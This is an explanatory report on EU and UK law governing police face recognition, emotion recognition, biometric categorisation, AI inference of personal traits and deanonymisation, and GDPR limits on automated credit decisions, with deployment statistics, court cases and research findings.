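Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act bans police and anyone acting for them from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Remote biometric identification means recognizing people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting ten minutes before running the search. Publicly accessible spaces include streets, stations, shops and stadiums, but not prisons or border checkpoints.

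The ban has three narrow exceptions. Police may use live face recognition to look for particular victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They may also use it to look for someone suspected or convicted of any of the 16 kinds of crime listed in Annex II, if the offense carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but not shoplifting or skipping a court date.

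Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that allows live searches, and a country may allow fewer purposes than the Act does, or none. The police force must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, it needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, which must limit the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency the force may start at once, but it must ask for approval within 24 hours, and if approval is refused, it must stop and delete everything it gathered. It must also notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems of each use.

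Article 5 is therefore mainly a use rule with a permit requirement. It also includes an action rule, which forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on the system's output. The remedies are weaker than they look because the Act's large fines for breaking a ban apply to companies, while each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

### Recorded footage and identity checks

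The ban does not apply when there is a significant delay between filming and searching, and the search is classified as high-risk instead. Article 26(10) covers targeted searches for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, even a minor one. Police need approval, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They may not run untargeted searches, with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a particular missing person, and they may not base an adverse decision solely on the search's output.

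Police do not need approval to use the system for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offense. This covers the most common search, in which detectives have a picture of an unknown thief and want a name. The approval requirement mostly applies later, when police search hours of footage from across a city for someone they have already identified. The distinction makes some sense because tracking a person's movements reveals far more than naming a face, but police are most likely to pick an innocent person during initial identification.

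One-to-one checks are a separate case, in which a system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. It compares the person's face with one stored picture, usually at their request, and an error normally means that they are denied access. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat such uses, for example unlocking a phone, as outside the high-risk class, while real-time identification in public spaces will generally remain high-risk.

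### Two people before anyone acts

Article 14(5), the clearest action rule in the Act, applies to high-risk systems for remote biometric identification. It forbids the deployer to act or make any decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. It does not limit the camera, the watchlist or the purpose. A store guard who gets an alert may look at the match, but he may not stop the customer until he and a colleague have each confirmed it. The system's logs must identify the people who checked the match, so an inspector can find a breach without understanding the software.

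However, EU or national law may waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. A supermarket could then need two people to confirm a suspected shoplifter's identity, while the police need only one to confirm a murder suspect's. Two checks also provide less protection than they appear to if both people compare the same two pictures after seeing the software's match, since experiments on human review suggest that people often defer to such suggestions.

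The ban on live searches, its exceptions and the permit requirement for each use already apply, like the Act's other original bans. Articles 14(5) and 26(10) are part of the high-risk duties, so they don't apply until December 2027. Article 5 already requires the rights assessment for live searches, but the article that defines what such an assessment must contain doesn't apply until December 2027 either. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems already on the market that public authorities use.

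### How member states have used the exceptions

Police in Frankfurt have stayed close to the EU text. In July 2025 they began using live face recognition in the district around the main station, under a Hesse state law. They may look for missing people, for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for people thought to pose a terrorist threat, and each search needs a judge's order. Sweden's government drafted a law in 2025 that would let its police use the exceptions too. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU justice policy, so the ban does not fully bind their police.

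In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned marches such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use face recognition for all petty offenses, including attendance at a banned march. The maximum fine was about €500, so these offenses fell far below the four-year threshold. Civil liberties groups argued that the law broke Article 5. The best defense of the law was that Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute for comparison, which might make the search retrospective. Article 5's ban would then not apply, and Article 26(10), which requires a judge or another authority to approve many retrospective searches, was not yet in force. But if the institute replies within minutes, the search closely resembles the slightly delayed searches that the definition of "real-time" was written to include.

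A far larger crowd than in earlier years marched anyway in June 2025, and police did not fine ordinary participants. But people could not have known this when deciding whether to march, and some may have stayed home for fear that a camera would recognize them.

### London's figures

London has used live recognition much more than any EU city has, and its main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), publishes a line of data for every deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October, 280 of them at what the force calls crime hotspots and 15 at events. Adding up the rows gives these totals:

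| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Faces seen (estimate) | about 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,878 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,496 |

That is one false alert for every 273,000 faces, or about 6 for every 1,000 alerts. The force usually quotes false alerts as a share of faces, which gives a tiny number. An officer about to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is also small here. The rate per face was similar the year before. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts in more than three million faces for that year, and none of those alerts led to an arrest.

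The table has no column for misses, and nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. The face count also includes the same person each time they pass.

A police force in the EU could not lawfully have run most of these operations. Article 5 requires a judge or an independent authority to approve a search for particular people on specified grounds, but the Met scans busy streets for anyone on its watchlists, which mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 people. At the Notting Hill Carnival, the cameras produced 221 alerts and 129 arrests over two days in August. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at the carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification rules. The other 79 had done nothing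 new that justified an arrest. British police regard such checks as part of supervising dangerous people, but none of the exceptions in Article 5 covers a person who has served a sentence and is not suspected of anything further.

### Working out the false alerts

The share of alerts that are right depends on the crowd as much as on the software. Let *N* be the number of people who pass and *h* the number of them who are on the watchlist. Let *t* be the chance that the system spots a listed person and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags an unlisted one. Then:

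- correct alerts = *h* × *t*
- false alerts = (*N* − *h*) × *f*
- share of alerts that are correct = *ht* ÷ [*ht* + (*N* − *h*)*f*]

Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras on a Saturday. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software and found that it spotted 89 percent of people on the watchlist at one of its looser settings. With 10,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The Met now uses a stricter setting, and its own record implies one wrong flag per 273,000 passers-by. The table keeps *t* at 89 percent for simplicity, although a stricter setting would also miss more people on the watchlist.

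| Listed people in the crowd | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 6,000 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 76% |
| 12 | 1 in 273,000 | 10.7 | 0.07 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 in 273,000 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 92% |

When the looser setting is used and one person in the crowd is on the watchlist, about four in five alerts are for the wrong person, even though the software is wrong about only one passer-by in 6,000.

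The same arithmetic applies to a trial on London's railways. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, gives final figures of more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000. At the Met's error rate, one would expect about two false alerts from that many people, so nothing suggests that the software was unusually bad; apparently, almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras.

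The system compares every face with every watchlist entry, so doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. The Met's rate with about 18,000 entries is roughly one error in five billion comparisons. The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British parliament's science office. If a force loaded all of them at the same error rate per comparison, the Saturday crowd of 20,000 would produce about 67 false alerts. A legal limit on who may be on a watchlist therefore also limits errors, even though it sets no accuracy standard.

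### Who gets the false alerts

The Met says NPL's tests show that its system treats ethnic groups equally at the settings it uses. At looser settings, the system produced more false alerts for Black people than for others in the same tests. The result at the Met's stricter settings is limited evidence of equal treatment, because a test with a few hundred volunteers produces too few false alerts at such settings to show whether some groups would get more of them.

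On the street, eight of the 10 people the system wrongly flagged between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Police stopped six of the ten and arrested none. The sample is small, and cameras often stand in areas with many Black residents, but even if 40 percent of the people passing had been Black, chance alone would give eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 such years. The makeup of the watchlist could explain part of the disparity, since software tends to confuse people with others of the same ethnicity, but Black Londoners would still face more of the mistaken stops.

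Retrospective searches have a much worse record. In December 2025, NPL published tests of the Cognitec algorithm that British forces use to search the Police National Database. NPL measured how often a search for someone not in the database wrongly returned a candidate. At a low setting, this happened in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. Police chiefs responded in the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that training and established procedures protect the public from the bias. Trained operators look at every result before passing one on to an investigator.

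Several oversight bodies were unhappy that the bias had taken so long to be made public. The ICO, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias despite regular meetings. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, wrote that if there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, this was "more by luck than design".

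A stricter match threshold reduces the bias. The Guardian reported that police chiefs raised the threshold after they learned of the problem in 2024, then lowered it again when the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. The Home Office says a new algorithm, which it has tested and describes as unbiased, will be available to forces from 2027.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

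In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police had a poor still from the store's security video, and the state police searched it against a database that included driver's license photos. An old license photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb, came back as a possible match. A detective put the photo in a six-photo lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. She chose Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they could see that it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case.

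Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They must first have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

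The rule about lineups is the most important. Software that searches millions of photos for a face will find people who look like the thief. If police then ask a witness to choose between one of them and five other people, she will tend to choose the lookalike. The lineup will seem to confirm the match but will add very little evidence.

The AI Act's ban would not have prevented Williams's arrest, because the search used old footage. The approval requirement in Article 26(10) probably would not have either, because detectives were making an initial identification from a picture of the crime. The rule against relying solely on the software's output might have, but the police could have cited the lineup as additional evidence. Under Article 14(5), two trained people might have noticed that the faces differed, but they might equally have agreed that the two men looked alike, since that resemblance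 was why the software had matched Williams.

Detroit's new rule would have prevented the arrest, because the police had no independent evidence against him. An input rule that kept driver's license photos out of police searches would also have prevented it, but that rule would block every search that would have found a guilty person through a license photo. The Detroit rule prevents only the arrests for which the police can find no other evidence.

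Britain's police inspectorate reported similar habits in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others acted on possible matches without enough further inquiry, or uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, so the people in those photos remained open to a false match. In its audits, the data regulator likewise found weaker compliance for retrospective searches than for live recognition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports.

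The AI Act is therefore strictest about live searches, although the known wrongful arrests have come mostly from recorded pictures. In a live search, an officer has the person in front of them and can compare faces and ask for a name. In a retrospective search, the picture is often bad, the database is enormous, and the suspect learns about the match when the police arrive at the door. EU legislators were stricter about live cameras because they scan everyone in the square. That reason is sound, but strict rules on live searches do little for a person in Williams's position.

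### British law

Britain has no statute on police face recognition. Forces rely on their common law powers and have to comply with general laws on data protection, human rights, equality and police procedure. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* lists these laws, along with a code of practice for surveillance cameras, and says that police destroy the watchlist after each live operation.

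The courts have accepted live face recognition by police on conditions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because the force had not done enough to check its software for bias. The judges did not rule out live recognition under a clearer policy.

The Met wrote such a policy. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black man who worked to keep young people away from knife crime, challenged it. The system had wrongly flagged Thompson near London Bridge in 2024, and officers held him for some twenty minutes and asked for his fingerprints. The High Court ruled for the Met in 2026. According to the force, the court found that the policy complied with human rights law and contained clear and effective safeguards.

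Parliament has moved slowly. A government consultation closed in February 2026, and in July the chair of a House of Lords committee asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why she had allowed the technology to spread from vans to fixed cameras without a proper legal basis. Mahmood replied that a legal basis already existed, but that 43 forces needed a stronger framework to use the technology consistently, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

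The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. Police would have to show that their use of face recognition is proportionate and based on intelligence, with officers believing that wanted people could be in the area. Technologies would need independent tests for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will include specific powers and obligations for the bodies that use the technology. The announcement does not mention a judge's approval for each operation or a list of serious crimes.

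Much therefore depends on how the bill defines its terms. London's police could probably say that wanted people might be on almost any busy street. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he was still waiting for the bill to reach Parliament. Eight days later, a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into police technology.

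### The case for the cameras and the case against

The police defend live face recognition by pointing to the arrests it has led to. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, credits it with more than 2,100 since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. He says that the force signposts its cameras, that trained officers review every alert, and that about 80 percent of Londoners support the technology. He has also asked Parliament not to over-regulate it. The arrests are hard to dismiss because they included people wanted for rape and child abuse whom officers had failed to find in other ways or had not had time to look for.

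The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street furniture for six months, scanned over 470,000 people and made 173 arrests. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same period a year earlier. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of other changes in Croydon. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the comparison properly. The Met nevertheless decided to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

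Civil liberties groups object to the data the system takes in, and would object even if the software never made a mistake. Big Brother Watch describes people at railway stations as caught in a "digital police line-up" without realizing it. In London the system checked about 1,600 faces for every alert, and nearly all of those people had given the police no reason to check them. The police reply that the system almost immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, so nothing happens to most of them. That is a good reply as long as the watchlist contains only people the police ought to be looking for, but Hungary's parliament extended the permitted searches from crimes to attendance at a march with a single vote.

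Not all the groups favour the EU's rules. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch advised the British government against copying the AI Act, calling the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The exemption for initial identifications and the option to drop the second reviewer give that criticism some support. The legal charity JUSTICE (2026) proposed a law based on purpose and function, which would cover any tool that public bodies use to identify, match, monitor or profile people for law enforcement.

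The two definitions could give different results for a trial that the Met announced in November 2026. A hundred officers are carrying handheld devices that scan the face of a person in front of them. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticized the scans as intrusive and done without consent. The device plainly counts under JUSTICE's definition. Under the AI Act, a lawyer could argue that a person who stands still and faces an officer's device is actively involved, so the identification is not "remote". In that case, neither the ban nor the two-person rule would apply.

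## Emotion recognition and inferred traits

Police use face recognition to identify people, but other software uses a face or a recorded voice to guess what a person feels or believes. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans inferring people's emotions at work and in education, and Article 5(1)(g) bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, beliefs or sexual orientation. Both bans combine an input rule with a use rule, because they depend on the data the software starts from and on what it concludes. They don't cover a company that reaches the same conclusion from other data, and language models can now draw many conclusions from ordinary writing.

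### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to market or use AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The 2021 proposal for the Act did not include this ban (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). Legislators added it because they doubted the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because they thought employees and students were in a poor position to object.

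The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give dozens of examples. They do not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them. On the Commission's reading, the ban works out as follows:

| System | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A call center listens for anger in its employees' voices | Banned |
| It uses the same software only to train them, with no effect on their jobs | Allowed |
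| It listens for anger in its customers' voices | Not banned, but high-risk |
| Software infers an employee's stress from her typing rhythm | Banned |
| Software infers her mood from the words in her messages | Outside the ban |
| Software judges a job applicant's emotions in a video interview | Banned |
| A sensor detects that a truck driver is tired | Outside the ban, since fatigue is a physical state |
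| Exam software tracks a student's eyes to catch cheating | Outside the ban, unless it also infers anxiety |

The Act has no exception for employee training, but the European Commission allows emotion recognition for that purpose if the results do not reach personnel staff and cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. This adds an action rule to the ban, since the same inference from the same voice is lawful as long as nobody can use it against the employee. An inspector would have to find out who opened the reports, because examining the software would not show whether these conditions were met.

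The call center has had to tell customers about the software since August 2026, when the Act's transparency duties began to apply. It could still use the customer version to grade its employees. If one employee's callers usually end up angrier than her colleagues' callers, her manager learns something about her work without inferring her feelings. That may be fair, because he could learn the same thing by listening to the calls.

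The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. An employer may use software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but may not screen staff for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so a shop cannot monitor its cashiers' emotions to prevent theft. An employer may measure stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the results to assess job performance.

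A vendor cannot avoid the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work by calling anger an "attitude". But the Commission does not count merely detecting a smile as emotion recognition, so a broadcaster may track how often its presenters smile at the camera. A supermarket could presumably also count its cashiers' smiles and let a manager judge from the counts who seems unhappy.

### Why written messages escape

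Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use such data, because the Act elsewhere defines emotion recognition systems that way and the Commission wants the rules to have a consistent scope. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say and could interpret the ban more broadly.

In the AI Act, biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. Unlike in the GDPR, it does not have to make the person identifiable. A voice qualifies because software can measure its pitch, volume and speed, and typing qualifies because keystroke rhythm is a behavioral characteristic, but the words themselves do not qualify. Suppose an employee types "Fine, I'll do it again" to her manager. The ban on emotion recognition at work covers software that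 infers irritation from how she hit the keys but not software that infers it from the sentence, which is probably the better clue.

A call center could also transcribe its employees' calls and have a language model judge their mood from the transcripts. A regulator could argue that the data began as a voice recording. The company would reply that a transcript contains only words, which is a strong argument under the Commission's interpretation.

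One argument for treating text differently from voice is that people choose their words, while few can control a tremor in their voice. A ban on analyzing all text would also cover harmless tools, such as an email program that warns a writer that a draft sounds rude. But employees can't refuse to write messages any more than they can refuse to speak, so the argument about unequal power applies to both. The argument about weak science gives the ban less lasting support because it weakens as the software becomes more accurate, whereas the objection to employers knowing what their staff feel becomes stronger.

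The GDPR applies to software that reads employees' messages, and the AI Act classifies systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behavior as high-risk, with duties from December 2027. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, gives more protection to people who get their work through apps, such as food couriers. It forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source. A delivery app therefore may not infer a courier's mood from his messages, but the AI Act's ban does not stop an insurance company from doing this to its office staff. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

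### Sorting people by face or voice

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. This list is shorter than the GDPR's list of special categories, which also includes health. Software that guesses an illness from a face is therefore high-risk instead of banned.

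As an example of a banned system, the European Commission describes a social media platform that analyzes the faces in users' photos to guess their politics and send them political messages. The ban doesn't cover guessing from what users post, because the Commission excludes social media activity from biometric categorization. It also excludes clothes and accessories such as scarves and crosses. The ban therefore stops software from inferring someone's religion from a tattoo but not from a headscarf, although people choose both.

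Regulators can apply this ban fairly easily. The Commission's examples include software that "claims to be capable" of deducing race from a voice, so a regulator could probably act on a sales brochure without testing whether the product works. Companies may still label lawfully acquired biometric data, for instance to check that a training set represents all ethnic groups. Police may also sort images of child abuse by features such as eye color or scars to help identify victims.

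### Traits in ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of what language models can infer from everyday writing. The researchers spent about 112 hours labeling 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, by hand for eight attributes of the writers, including age, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. The best, GPT-4, got 85.5 percent of the attributes right on its first guess, and its accuracy ranged from 62.5 percent for income to 97.8 percent for sex. Many of the clues were indirect. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne.

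After a commercial tool had deleted places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still identified location with about 55 percent accuracy, down from about 86 percent. The test favored the model somewhat, because the comments came from forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and the labels covered only what a careful human reader could find. The larger change was in cost and speed, as the researchers estimated that the model did the work 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than people.

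None of the eight attributes is a special category under the GDPR, though place of birth comes close to ethnic origin. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested political opinion, which is a special category. They collected writing by 3,511 members of Debate.org who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in one party's forum. They asked GPT-4o to infer each person's party from posts on subjects other than politics. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

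Posts about religion revealed more about users' politics than posts about sports or music, and words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" were useful clues. Accuracy held up when Lee and colleagues filtered out anything that looked political. The Reddit users were committed partisans, so people with milder views would probably be harder to classify. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, which may be more accurate.

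Software can infer personal traits without a language model. According to *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple statistical classifiers can often guess gender and country of origin from Reddit comments better than chance, though results vary by forum. Software can also infer traits from data the person did not write. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini guessed people's party preference from the advertisements websites had shown them. It was right 41.6 percent of the time, which beat the baselines.

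### From a text to a name

Models can also work out who wrote a text. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent identified 226 users (67 percent) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave up on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

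In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarized what each person had revealed, and software converted the summaries into vectors and picked the 100 closest accounts for each profile. Stronger models then chose the best candidate and gave each match a confidence score. When the confidence cutoff was set so that 99 percent of accepted matches were correct, the method found 45.1 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

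Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate would be lower for most users, because these people had linked their accounts in public and were not trying to hide. When they tried to link Reddit users' posts across different film forums, the method matched only 2.8 percent of them at the same level of precision. In both tests, every person the method searched for was in the pool of candidates. If many had been missing, a larger share of its matches would have been wrong, just as a police camera produces a larger share of false matches when few wanted people walk past. The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists who had expected anonymity, using interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. By the researchers' own manual check, the agent identified nine of them.

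The strongest result so far was achieved without web search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, all written for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also identified the account behind 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The model recognizes people whose other writing was in its training data, so the risk is greatest for those who have published a lot online.

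Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that compiles a profile of a person from public sources, starting with little more than a name and an employer or university. More than 90 percent of the facts it found were correct, and each profile took less than 10 minutes and cost under $3.

Falling costs also change what the GDPR covers, because whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time involved. When identifying a forum user took a skilled investigator several hours, a company could argue that pseudonymous posts were not personal data. That argument is much weaker when identification costs $4 a person.

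### What is left of the list

These experiments strengthen Solove's argument against lists of sensitive data, which was easier to dismiss when inferring sensitive traits required an expert and a large data set. If courts treat a post about science as political data because it can reveal the writer's politics, the strict rules cover almost everything people write. If they don't, a company can infer what the list is meant to protect without using any data on it.

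The Court of Justice has leaned toward the broad reading. In 2022 it ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the strict rules applied. In a 2023 case about Meta it added that those rules apply regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company wanted it. Taken literally, these rulings would put most large collections of text under the strict rules. Regulators do not and could not enforce the GDPR that way, so in practice they decide which inferences matter.

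The lists are still defensible because most abuse is not sophisticated. A list stops an employer from asking about union membership on a form, or a data broker from openly selling the names of people with depression. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the GDPR's list to ban online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special-category data. A platform might get around this with a vague audience segment that happens to contain mostly Muslims, but it cannot offer advertisers a segment called "Muslims". The lists work best against companies that have to write down what they are doing, because an inspector can find a database column labeled "religion", or an instruction telling a model to guess it, far more easily than an inference within a model's calculations.

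### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating the inference itself. They argued that the GDPR gives people much weaker rights over what companies conclude about them than over the data the companies collect. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, for example, the Court of Justice held that applicants could see the personal data in an official's legal analysis, but that data protection law gave them no right to the analysis.

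The proposed right covers high-risk inferences, which are those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are both hard to verify and used in important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could later challenge an inference as unreasonable.

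Wachter and Mittelstadt's rule would apply to the inference, which comes between the data and the action. Suppose an employer wants to predict from staff messages who is likely to resign, and to leave those people out of a training program. The employer would have to justify basing the prediction on the messages before excluding anyone, even if it had collected them lawfully. The rule would apply whether the prediction came from a voice, typing rhythm or words, so it would include the messages that Article 5(1)(f) does not cover.

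The reliability requirement would block many inferences. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them union members, uses software that flags 80 percent of the members and 20 percent of everyone else. It flags 40 members and 190 other people, so about five in six of the flags are wrong. But if the software were right about 99 percent of each group, about five in six of the flags would be correct. A reliability test alone might then let the company use it, so the requirement that the inference be acceptable would have to prevent that use.

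The weakest part of the proposal is that somebody has to decide which inferences are acceptable. The company writes the first justification and has an incentive to make it sound good, and it may claim that the details of its method are a trade secret. Courts would need years to settle which inferences are reasonable, and they would probably start from the traits the GDPR already lists. Still, a regulator would have a written justification and test results to examine, which is more than it usually gets now, and the company would have to think about the inference before making it.

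The right would do little to restrain private individuals. The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes, and the GDPR has a similar exemption, although it probably would not cover publishing the results. For example, a man who pays an AI agent $4 to find out which of his former girlfriends wrote an anonymous post will not submit a justification first. Laws against stalking and harassment apply to what he does with her name, but before that, he may be stopped only if the agent's provider has trained it to refuse.

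## Credit scores and the GDPR rule on automated decisions

An inference about a person usually matters most when somebody acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR is the EU's general limit on decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. A French law of 1978 already barred courts from judging someone's behavior on the basis of an automated profile, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a similar right against automated judgments of their creditworthiness, reliability or work. Banks have used statistical scores for decades, so courts have worked out much of Article 22's meaning in disputes about credit.

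### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It applies only if there is a decision, software alone produced it, and the consequences are serious. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a serious consequence.

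The rule is harder to apply to the price of a loan, because the GDPR sets no threshold for what counts as a significant effect. Suppose the bank in Lyon lends the woman her €8,000 over four years. If its software sets the interest rate at 6 percent instead of 5, she pays about €175 more in total, and at 15 percent she pays about €1,840 more. The extra €1,840 is arguably significant, but the extra €175 probably isn't. A bank that never refuses anyone but charges some people far more might still escape the rule.

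Although the GDPR calls its rule on automated decisions a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition. A regulator can therefore act against a bank even if no applicant has complained.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The bank in Lyon would probably rely on the contract. But under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would also work. A bank whose loan officers handled the same applications last year would struggle to meet that test. An online lender that gets 50,000 requests a month for small sums has a better case. Relying on consent is also difficult, because an applicant does not give it freely if the bank will lend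 on no other terms.

When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22(4) adds an input rule that bars automated decisions based on special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The Court of Justice has defined such data broadly, so the woman in Lyon could argue that her payments to a pharmacy or a church bring her whole application under this stricter rule.

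### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, uses the behavior of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely a person is to repay, and sells the prediction to banks and other businesses. One lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

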